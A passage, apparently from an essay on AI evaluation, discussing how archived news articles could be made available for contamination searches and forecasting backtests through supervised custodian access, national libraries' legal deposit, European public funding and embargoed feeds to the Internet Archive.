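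Supervised access would keep the text inside an archive or library. An evaluator would send in a program, the custodian would run it, and only scores or short extracts would leave. This suits contamination searches, because the evaluator only needs to know which questions appear in the collection. The custodian can also backtest models with downloadable weights on its own computers. Backtesting commercial models is much harder, because an agent built on one normally sends every article it reads to the developer's servers, and publishers are trying to prevent AI companies from getting that text without permission. For such a backtest, the developer would have to agree not to keep the articles or train on them.

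National libraries could be custodians. In countries such as Britain, France and Denmark, legal deposit laws let them collect websites without asking each publisher for permission. But they often restrict access to reading rooms or approved researchers, and they usually crawl most of the national web only once or a few times a year, though they may save selected news sites more often. The larger problem is that about 93% of the sites in Nieman Lab's May sample are in the United States, which has no general legal deposit law for websites.

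More public funding could improve access and coverage. *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026) reports that 24 organisations have signed a declaration asking public authorities to treat web crawling, storage and indexing as European public infrastructure. A European archive could also crawl American news sites, but it would face the same blocks unless publishers gave it access.

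In the comments on Techdirt's article, a reader who manages websites suggested a compromise in which publishers would send the Internet Archive a private feed of their articles under an embargo. The Archive would store each version with its date but open it to researchers only after the embargo ended. An embargo of a few months would hardly affect backtests, since testers have to wait for questions to resolve anyway. An embargo of several years would make the articles much less useful, because the leading models would probably have learned the outcomes by then.
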